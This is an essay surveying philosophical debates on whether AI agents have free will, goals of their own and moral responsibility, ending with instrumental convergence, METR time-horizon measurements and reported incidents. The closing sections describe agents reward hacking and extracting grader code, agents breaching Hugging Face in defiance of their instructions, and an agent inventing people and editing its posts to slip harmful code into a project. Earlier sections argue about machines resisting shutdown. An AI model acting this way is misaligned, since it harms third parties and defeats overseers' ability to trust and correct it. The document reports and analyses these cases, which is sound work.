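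Many AI systems act only when somebody prompts them, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm concluded in 2018 that they don't act on their own. He preferred to describe a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. List replies that he claims free will for a system only while it is making choices. Between prompts it may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance, and he thinks it would be fair to say that such a drone takes initiatives. Luna, which made decisions for months under one broad instruction, is a civilian example.

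### Two attempts to show that current systems qualify

List sets out criteria and leaves open whether any current system meets them. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argues that some already do. Ethical Psychology's blog post *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) reproduces the abstract of his paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Martela examines Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an assassin drone he made up. Aalto University's press release *AI meets the conditions for having free will* compares Spitenik's abilities to those of today's unmanned aircraft.

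Martela applies List's conditions by asking whether an observer has to assume that a system chooses freely in order to understand and predict what it does. If so, he says, it has "functional free will". Agents of this kind set their own goals, break them into plans and revise the plans when they fail. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, Martela also finds that they make different choices in similar situations and that their goals guide their actions in ways an observer couldn't otherwise predict. He concludes that the "only viable" way to explain both systems is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He doesn't claim that they are conscious, or that they have what he calls physical free will, in which intentions would change the course of physical events.

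The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A coin toss also produces different results in similar situations, so this behaviour shows that Voyager faces alternatives in the relevant sense only if its goals explain the differences. Martela could give Spitenik any abilities he liked, so the drone can illustrate the argument but not confirm it. Voyager is better evidence because it exists, and because an observer would learn very little from a description of its circuits about why it does one thing before another. Even so, "only viable" is a strong claim, because Voyager's developers know how they built it.

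List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will. In his view, the word "functional" may suggest a lesser version of the real thing. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical version for machines to fall short of.

Martela accepts that humans may have more freedom than these systems over their overarching purposes, but ScienceBlog reports that he considers this a difference of degree. He also thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner remains responsible. Martela thinks the drone's developer similarly carries the main responsibility.

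In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) had already tried to test language models for free will. Under his definition, based on Dennett's work, a system has free will if it deliberates rationally, keeps its decisions in line with its values and changes them in response to reasons. He gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic a story about a self-driving car that must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Each model had to rate both outcomes on a scale from −100 to +100 and choose on that basis. Porter set the models' temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero so that any free will they displayed would be compatible with determinism.

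All four models sacrificed the passenger. When Porter told them that the passenger was their mother, all four saved her and let the pedestrians die. He then added pedestrians until each model changed its decision, which took between 3 and 20 pedestrians. When friends in the story pleaded with the model, the number needed rose to between 5 and 500. Porter then asked the models to review their decisions for inconsistencies. All of them found some, three disagreed with earlier decisions, and two proposed revising their moral framework. Porter concluded that the models respond to reasons and show key features of compatibilist free will.

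The experiment can't support such a strong claim. A language model has no mother and the death was fictional, so the answers may show only how people in the training text talk about such cases. Porter acknowledges that the models may be imitating people and that he tested few scenarios and models. His test was also easy to pass. He said the hypothesis would fail if the decisions stayed the same whatever details were added to the story, but almost any program gives different answers to different inputs. Several of the reported ratings, such as −175, fall outside the scale. Porter also says that the models experienced discomfort at their inconsistencies, but he had asked them to reflect on any such conflict, and his only evidence was their replies.

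If Martela is right, people built an AI with free will some time ago, and hardly anyone noticed. This suggests that he and List mean something more modest than most people do when they talk about a machine with a will of its own. List thinks corporations and probably great apes also meet his conditions, though he thinks apes largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. His argument makes it quite credible that a machine could have this modest kind of free will. Predicting that machines will defy their owners requires a further argument, because a system can choose freely in his sense and spend all its time serving somebody else's aims.

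### Philosophers who reject the framework

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked English-speaking philosophers around the world for their views on 100 questions. In PhilPapers' *Free will* results, 59% of the 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% towards libertarianism and 11% towards the view that there is no free will. Most of them therefore don't think that determinism alone would stop a machine from having free will. A compatibilist may still deny that a machine could have it, by requiring something else that machines lack, such as consciousness or the right kind of history. *Against Coercion* (2026), however, argues that naturalistic versions of compatibilism never demand a power that only a living thing could have.

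Libertarians about free will (unrelated to political libertarians) think that people have free will but couldn't have it in a deterministic world. The American philosopher Robert Kane is the best known of them. As Porter summarises his view, free choices can't follow entirely from earlier events and the laws of nature, and quantum indeterminacy makes such choices possible. *Against Coercion* adds that libertarians want the indeterminism to originate within the agent. List's toy system won't satisfy them, because its complete state of the world still allows only one future.

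For a libertarian, an ordinary computer is therefore a poor candidate. Even its "random" numbers usually come from a formula that would produce the same numbers from the same starting point. An engineer could replace the formula with a device that measures quantum events, and the shop agent's decision about the mugs would then be undetermined. But the device would only add a coin toss that nobody could predict even in principle, and it would be strange to say that this gave the agent free will. Libertarians have to explain why an undetermined event in a brain is a person's own choice and not an accident. If they can do this by pointing to how the event fits into the person's efforts and reasons, someone could try to build the same arrangement into a machine. Only libertarians who tie free will to living bodies or immaterial souls can rule machines out altogether.

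Sceptics such as the philosopher Derk Pereboom and the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky deny that even humans have free will. Sapolsky argues that our choices are the inevitable result of a chain of causes that began before we were born, so we are never their ultimate source. List doesn't try to refute scepticism in general, but he points out that law, economics and history all explain people as agents who choose. If we gave up that assumption, he thinks we would have to explain people much as we explain air molecules. A sceptic can reply that even if we need to talk about choice to understand people, that doesn't show that anyone ultimately deserves blame or praise. Much of this disagreement is about what "free will" should mean.

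If the sceptics are right, no machine will ever have free will, because nothing does. But then a human shopkeeper would be no freer than an AI shopkeeper. The lack of free will also wouldn't make machines safer. The chain of causes that Sapolsky describes has produced people who pursue their own aims, resist interference and sometimes seize power, and a sceptic has no reason to think that a different chain couldn't produce a machine that does the same.

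## Objections: borrowed goals, life and consciousness

Several objections to free will in machines concern things that List's three conditions leave out, namely where a machine's goals come from, the fact that it is not alive, and the likelihood that it feels nothing.

### Goals that somebody else put there

An AI agent running a shop pursues a profit because its owner asked for one, and it does what owners ask because developers trained it to. Anything it might use to question the request, such as a dislike of cheating customers, also came from training. According to the objection, goals are not an agent's own if someone else installed them, and someone else installed all of a trained system's goals. Calì's *Free will and algorithms* quotes Kant on a similar worry about people. If earlier causes fixed everything we do, he thought, we would be like the mechanical figures of the inventor Jacques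 de Vaucanson. The nearest causes of our movements would be inside us, but the ultimate cause would be "entirely in an alien hand".

Derk Pereboom, the free-will sceptic, developed this worry into four stories about a Professor Plum, who murders someone called White. Caruso (2014) sets them out in a summary of Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. In every story Plum passes the tests that compatibilists usually set. He wants to kill White and is content to have that desire. With different reasons before him he would sometimes have refrained, selfish thinking is in character for him, and no irresistible urge drives him. Only the source of his thinking changes:

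1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he is bound to decide on murder, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life so that he will reason this way when the time comes.
3. Plum's community trains him to reason this way before he is able to resist.
4. Plum has a normal upbringing, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

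Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that the differences between the stories don't affect whether Plum is responsible. It shouldn't matter whether the neuroscientists acted a few seconds or forty years before the murder, or whether they or the neighbours shaped Plum. In the story where Plum has a normal upbringing, nobody manipulates him, but Pereboom thinks we would also excuse him if a machine that nobody designed had produced the same brain states. He concludes that Plum is never responsible, because factors beyond his control always determine his decision.

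Alfred Mele's zygote argument begins with a story quoted in *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011). A goddess named Diana knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, atom by atom inside a woman. She knows that it will grow into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man, and that in thirty years he will think carefully and then do what she wants. Mele's first premise is that Ernie isn't free, because of how Diana made him. His second is that Ernie's origin doesn't differ significantly from that of any normal person in a deterministic universe. To support the second premise, he imagines another deterministic universe where an identical egg forms naturally and Ernie lives an identical life. In neither universe does Ernie have any say over the egg, the rest of the world or the laws of nature. If both premises are true,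 nobody in a deterministic universe is free.

### Whether the argument singles out machines

A critic of AI can easily apply Pereboom and Mele's arguments to the shop agent by putting it in Ernie's place and its developers in Diana's. But those arguments are about people, so if they succeed, the agent's owner isn't free either. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, reduce such arguments to two premises: the manipulated person is neither free nor responsible, and nothing relevant separates that person from ordinary people in a deterministic world. Anyone who thinks people would be free in such a world but trained machines would not must accept the first premise and reject the second, which requires finding a relevant difference between a designed agent and a person who simply grew up.

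Using Ernie's story as evidence about robots is also odd, because the story seems to persuade people partly through what they already believe about robots. When Mele considers how someone might defend the premise that Ernie isn't free, he mentions the claim that Diana causes Ernie's behaviour much as designers program a robot's responses.

The relevant difference might be the maker's plan. Kearns presents Mele with a dilemma. If Ernie is unfree because of manipulation and determinism together, then determinism alone may be harmless, and ordinary people may be free. If determinism alone makes him unfree, Diana adds nothing to the argument. Kearns suggests that manipulation might matter because it makes Ernie somebody's tool, which is what a critic of machines wants to say about them. But in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer imagines ordinary parents who conceive Ernie with an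 equally specific intention about what he will do in thirty years. Fischer thinks their intention doesn't affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. De Marco and Cyr describe a kind woman, Natalie, who kills her neighbour after a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight. Nobody planned the murder, so if we excuse Natalie, it must be for some other reason.

AI developers are also much worse planners than Diana. Anthropic, for example, didn't intend its shop agent to give so many discounts. A model that learned from a vast amount of human writing, and then from rewards, most resembles the version of Plum who was trained by his community. Courts do hold people responsible even if they grew up among violent neighbours.

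Another possible difference is interference with an agent that already exists. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that when someone directly manipulates a decision, the result isn't an exercise of the victim's intentional agency at all. This would cover the neuroscientists' button, and perhaps an engineer who alters an AI agent's goals halfway through a task. It doesn't cover Diana, who finished her work before Ernie was born, or developers who finish training a system before anyone uses it. Mickelson thinks Ernie's freedom is undermined because he didn't create himself in the right way, not because of deterministic laws, but people don't create themselves either.

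The philosopher Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He starts with the Plum who had a normal upbringing, says it isn't clear that this Plum lacks responsibility, and applies the same doubt to each earlier story, back to the one with the button. Pereboom replies, in Caruso's account, that an open-minded person should let the manipulation stories influence what they think about the normal case. Both philosophers accept that the stories are alike in the relevant ways, so their disagreement depends largely on which verdict someone is more confident in. Neither philosopher gives a reason to treat machines differently from people.

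### Making a borrowed goal one's own

People don't choose the hunger and love for their children that evolution gave them, or the language and most of the manners they learned growing up. If people can still have goals of their own, they must be able to make a borrowed goal theirs after they acquire it.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this with second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. An addict may crave a drug but wish the craving didn't move him. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts against his own will in a way that a contented addict doesn't. On Frankfurt's view, it matters whether people endorse the desires they act on, not where those desires came from. De Marco and Cyr note that this commits him to holding nearly all the usual victims of manipulation responsible, including the version of Plum whose reasoning neuroscientists changed by pressing a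 button.

To meet Frankfurt's standard, the shop agent would need attitudes to its own inclinations, and those attitudes would have to affect what it does. Suppose it sees in its records that flattery makes it give discounts, and it wants to be less easily swayed. It writes itself a rule, follows it over the next month and corrects itself when it slips. Just saying that it regrets its generosity wouldn't count, since a language model can produce regretful sentences on request. Calì asks whether a chess computer could lose on purpose, as a champion might to let a promising young player win. A program whose only goal is to win can't do this, although its programmers could make it play a random move now and then. To lose on purpose, an agent would need another goal and a view about when that goal matters more than winning.

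Two of Mele's other characters suggest that endorsement isn't enough. As a boy, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but wasn't wholehearted about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted, and succeeded. He now kills a man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's while she slept. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits all her values, and she kills him. Many people blame Chuck but not Sally, although the two now endorse much the same things. They differ in how they acquired their values.

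To meet this historical standard, a machine would need a past in which its own judgement had shaped its values. The shop agent might start out eager to please, see over several years how this affects staff and customers, and gradually come to care more about fair dealing. It would need a lasting memory and some way to change its own dispositions. When a company retrains a model to give it new values, the model's position is more like Sally's. McKenna suggests that victims of such changes may be just as responsible as anyone else for what they do afterwards, but not for the character they act from. That seems sensible for a newly trained machine too, if it is responsible for anything.

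### How a digital agent could change and remain itself

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya proposes in *Against Coercion* that a digital agent would need five things: a drive to preserve itself, the ability to start acting without a prompt, continuity over time, responsiveness to reasons, and what she calls a stable Personality Frame. Responsiveness to reasons requires only that, in at least one other situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. Continuity requires a memory that carries beliefs, intentions and character from one period of activity to the next. Without an added memory, a language model has this only within a single conversation.

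The Personality Frame consists of the agent's basic reasoning abilities, stable preferences and higher-order goals. Sekatskaya thinks an agent changes its own character freely if and only if the change fits this frame and comes from within. For example, a shop agent that values honesty might develop by changing its sales methods after noticing that customers misunderstand its offers, and it would remain the same agent. If the owner deleted the honesty overnight to increase sales, Sekatskaya would count that as manipulation, comparable to hypnosis or to a neuroscientist tampering with someone's brain.

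An agent that can rewrite itself could presumably also delete its concern for people. Sekatskaya replies with an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. Those of us who care about babies would refuse it, even if we were offered a reward and were certain there would be no consequences, because we would judge the offer by our current values. A machine that really cared about people would have the same reason to keep its concern, but the argument doesn't apply to a machine that only behaves as if it cared.

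Ernie is a problem for this proposal, because his character can develop from within a stable frame exactly as Diana planned. Sekatskaya explains how a machine could own its later changes, but not the initial frame its developers gave it. A compatibilist can accept this, since nobody chooses their starting point. The requirement that changes fit the frame may also be too strict. Some new parents and religious converts report radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, and it would be strange to call them all unfree. But a frame loose enough to allow such conversions might also allow some changes that a developer imposed.

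Sekatskaya also argues that AI systems that qualify as agents should have a right to protection from interference they haven't agreed to. But a company's power to retrain an agent doesn't by itself make the agent unfree. In one of Pereboom's stories, which Caruso also reports, Joe is thinking of cheating on his taxes. A hidden device in his brain will force him to cheat if he gives enough attention to the moral reasons against it. He never does, and he cheats without the device's intervention. Pereboom thinks Joe is still to blame. If so, an agent's choices may be just as free when a developer could overwrite its values but never does.

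### Nothing at stake

Another objection comes from the biological view of agency, on which an agent must keep itself in existence. On this view, nothing can go well or badly for a system that doesn't sustain itself, so it has no goals of its own. Luna's interest in profit would then be Andon Labs' interest, however long Luna works unsupervised.

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, makes this case in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024). He says organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas somebody outside an algorithm supplies its target and its computational environment. An organism also has no program separable from its body, while engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware. Finally, organisms live in a "large world" where they must first work out what their problems are, but people define an algorithm's problems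 in advance. Jaeger concludes that AI only mimics agency, and that the current approach is extremely unlikely to produce real agency.

The point about defined problems looks weakest against current agents, since the instruction "Run this shop profitably" leaves Luna to discover most of the problems. The point about self-manufacture is much harder to answer, and Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros also rely on it in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They test language models against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had set out with earlier co-authors. They argue that a language model isn't a product of its own activity or even affected by it, that it doesn't generate its own norms, and that it is only partly the source of its exchanges with the world. They compare it to a library that talks. An agent with a memory does somewhat better, because the notes Luna writes today affect what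 it does tomorrow, though they don't keep it in existence.

A defender of machine agency can question the link between goals and survival. People on hunger strike pursue a goal that may kill them, and nobody thinks the goal is any less theirs. The biologist can reply that only a creature with a life to risk could care about anything enough to starve for it. That is a plausible account of how caring began on Earth, but it doesn't prove that caring couldn't begin another way.

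A robot that had to maintain itself would be a harder case for the biologists. Suppose it must find its own electricity and replace its worn parts, and nobody keeps a copy of its software. If it fails, it is gone for good, so in one sense it has something at stake. Jaeger could object that its designers wrote "keep the battery charged" into it, just as they might set the target of a thermostat. List quotes Keith Farnsworth's *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), which says the main obstacle for "present-day artificial robots" is their "lack of being a Kantian whole", meaning a system whose parts exist because of one another and for the sake of the whole. In a living cell, for instance, the membrane holds the enzymes together and the enzymes help to build the membrane. A robot that bought spare parts from a factory would fall short, but one that made all its own parts, including its controller,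 would come much closer. Nobody has built such a robot, but Farnsworth's standard doesn't mention carbon or cells. He also thinks that quite simple organisms may meet it, and that consciousness doesn't seem to be required.

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, writes in *Free Agents* (2023) that early organisms had to act to stay alive, and that more elaborate ways of choosing and reasoning evolved from there. He suggests that AI engineers may have to follow a similar order, first building an entity that acts on its own account and then letting its intelligence grow from that. Sekatskaya draws the opposite conclusion from language models, which reason about text but cannot start anything by themselves. She thinks it is an accident of evolution that animals could act before they could reason. Mitchell could reply that the models learned to reason from text written by living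 beings. Both Mitchell and Sekatskaya allow that a machine might one day have both capacities.

### Whether a free agent must be conscious

Even the self-maintaining robot might have no experiences. Some people would say that its survival then doesn't matter to it, because nothing feels good or bad to it, and that something with no point of view can't really choose.

Giulio Tononi and colleagues defend a stronger claim in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), that only a conscious being can choose freely. They start from integrated information theory, a disputed theory that consciousness depends on how much a system's physical parts affect one another as a single whole. In their view, a free choice must be caused by the chooser, only what exists in its own right can truly be a cause, and only something conscious exists in its own right. According to the theory, ordinary computer chips are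 barely integrated whatever software they run, so even a perfect simulation of a human brain running on them would be neither conscious nor free. But a machine whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do might be both.

List thinks that free will and consciousness are separate. He defines free will as something an observer can establish from outside, whereas consciousness is what it is like to be the system. In his example, a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that acts exactly as we do but experiences nothing, would still have goals, options and control over its actions. Conversely, a passive "experience machine" might have feelings but never choose or do anything. Humans have both, but List takes this to be a fact about how living things turned out.

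List's argument depends on how he defines free will. He concedes that free will would require consciousness if intentional agency did, as some philosophers believe, but he prefers "thin" definitions that don't build in such assumptions. Someone who thinks that an unfelt desire isn't a desire will reject the zombie example, because a being without feelings would have no goals to act on. List can answer that the zombie's "desires" would explain and predict its behaviour just as well as ours do. That answer is enough for an owner who wants to know whether a machine will resist being switched off, but it doesn't settle whether switching it off would harm it.

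### Free will and blame

Caruso explains that by "free will" Pereboom means the control someone needs to be responsible in the "basic desert" sense. Someone responsible in this sense deserves blame or praise simply for having done the act while understanding its moral status, not because blaming them would improve their behaviour. List uses the term to describe and explain how an agent acts, and he treats responsibility as a further, moral question. Plum appears to meet List's three conditions even when the neuroscientists press the button, because his own intention still makes the difference to whether he kills. List could accept that Plum has free will and still look for something else that excuses him.

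List holds that responsibility requires moral understanding as well as free will. On his view, a shop agent could have free will when it overcharges a customer but deserve no blame if it doesn't understand why cheating is wrong. Pereboom denies that even the agent's owner could deserve blame in the basic sense. He does accept a forward-looking form of responsibility, which would give people grounds to correct a machine that has done harm without settling whether it had a free choice.

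### Which objections rule machines out

The arguments about borrowed goals that rule out every possible machine also rule out people. If manipulation takes away freedom only when someone tampers with an existing agent, developers could avoid the problem by not tampering with it once it exists. Frankfurt, Mele's examples and Sekatskaya all suggest standards that require things someone could try to build: attitudes to one's own desires, lasting memory, and the ability to revise one's character.

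Jaeger's argument counts against algorithms on ordinary computers, and he thinks more progress of the present kind won't help. His argument leaves open a machine that makes and maintains itself, though it might be so like an organism that people would argue about whether to call it artificial life. Integrated information theory also excludes software on conventional chips but not every artificial device. Those who insist on living tissue or an immaterial soul can still exclude every machine, but they would have to explain what the tissue or soul contributes that nothing else could.

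Calì's objection is more cautious. He thinks a modest, compatibilist kind of freedom is only a matter of time, but that engineers can't reproduce free will in the ambitious sense because nobody knows what it is. He accepts that they might if someone came to understand it. His argument assumes that people must understand something before they can make it. Language model training gives some reason to doubt that, because developers routinely produce abilities they can't fully explain.

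## How far AI systems have come to act on their own

If developers can produce abilities they don't fully understand, they might also produce aims they never intended. The way they train agents gives some reason to expect this. In a task with many steps, something usually goes wrong, such as a missing file or a program that won't run. An agent that stops there earns no reward, but one that tries another route sometimes does, so training favours persistence. An agent that earns rewards by working around a broken tool may work around a security rule in the same way, since both can keep it from finishing the task.

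OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which one of the company's models increasingly searched for hidden files, looked for the code that would grade it and tested the limits of its tools. The training reinforced these habits. One agent, assigned to recreate a piece of software, found a way to copy the original instead and received a high reward for submitting the copy. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the developers didn't intend.

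### Subgoals that many goals share

A persistent agent is still working on somebody else's task. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with almost any goal will also come to want certain other things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2014, and it is now called instrumental convergence. An agent that is switched off or given a new goal stops pursuing the old one, so it has a reason to resist both, whether its goal is to make a profit, cure malaria or win at chess. Money and computing power would help with all three. Nobody would have to give the machine a desire to survive, because that desire would follow from its other goals.

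*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, turns part of this argument into mathematics. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Each of the four states gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent always heads for the highest. Each state is equally likely to score highest, so staying on is the best choice in three quarters of cases. The agent doesn't value survival for its own sake, but most of the states it might prefer can be reached only by staying on.

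The paper measures the power of a position by the best score an agent could reach from it, averaged over many possible ways of scoring the outcomes. With *n* final states to choose from and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), which gives 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The theorem covers much larger networks of states. Roughly, if one action keeps open a copy of every option that another action offers, and more besides, then under most ways of assigning scores the first action is at least as likely to be the best one. The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that knows its world completely and always chooses perfectly. Even then, power isn't always worth seeking. In a counterexample in the appendix, one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to one with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is more likely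 to be the best.

The theorem is based on a count of the goals an agent could have, but developers don't choose goals at random. They train a model to be helpful or to get high scores, which might give it one of the many goals that favour staying on or one of the few that don't. Elstner, who defends the theorems in an online discussion, accepts that Turner's own work doesn't show that an individual trained agent will probably seek power, but cites later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends the results in that direction.

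Philosophers have challenged several parts of the argument. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that none of the main defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. A weaker tendency to seek power need not lead to this. A shop agent might prefer to keep running but still give way when its owner wants to close the shop. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that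 the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, criticises the argument but accepts part of it. He assumes that an agent's desires are random and finds that a rational agent would then be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the second bias. It argues that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it hasn't failed to do anything rationality requires. This seems right about the moment after the change. But before the change, the agent still has the old goal and can see that the change would be bad for that goal, much as people who care about babies would refuse Sekatskaya's Psychopathy Pill.

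There is still reason to take unplanned power-seeking seriously, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how likely it is. The likelihood depends on which goals training produces, and researchers can learn that only by observing trained systems.

### How long AI agents can work alone

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability to carry out long tasks by their time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took them anywhere from a second to 16 hours. Models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

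P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how steeply success falls. The model's 50% horizon is *h*, because P is one half when *t* equals *h*. For 80% success, (*t*/*h*)^β has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of only one hour.

A four-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours. The model itself might need only ten minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended.

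In its revised estimates of January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

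METR says that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so to estimate it METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The set has very few of these for a model that completes nearly everything up to 16 hours. The test can then show that the model's horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 100.

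METR turned to longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities have become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choices such as which line of research to pursue, because people may not know for years whether the choice was good.

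This matters for autonomy because an agent that works alone for a month has to decide what is worth doing next. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already warned that the original tasks all came from software and research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI handles far shorter tasks in messy everyday work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. From August to October 2026, METR reviewed how Anthropic uses its own models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff said research was advancing mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

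AI systems' ability to work on their own has grown very quickly on well-defined tasks and less impressively on others. These figures don't measure autonomous agency, because METR chose the goal of every task. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it couldn't settle on a clear time horizon, because the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

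### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into in the specified way.

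In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next, mainly from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that models write out as they work. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared system. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some took charge and assigned work to others. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its internal systems and some private data. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

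The agents apparently went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. By its count, 97 mentioned the grader, 89 hoped to find a solution or records of other attempts, 66 wanted access or credentials more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The categories overlap, and nobody had time to check the sorting closely. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the agents had found the flags, so they could have submitted them on the first night and received full marks.

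The agents understood their instructions, which told them to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A few refused to take part. Another agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulation. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six transcripts, and none did so. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

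Instrumental convergence predicts some of this behaviour. The agents collected access and credentials without a clear plan for using them, because they might prove useful later. They cared much less about staying in operation. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their run, so that others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers believed they could no longer pass, so surviving would not have helped them reach their goals. That fits the theory, which says that an agent values survival only as a means to its goals, but the theory doesn't explain why they cared about the other agents' results.

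OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents, and it believes that this habit of cooperating spread to settings where it had never allowed cooperation. It also found that its agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems during the same test. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

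These accounts have limits. OpenAI has an interest in how people understand the incident. It could also remove non-public information from the independent report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

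### The British test

A few weeks later, the UK government's AI Security Institute had its own incident during a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

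In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

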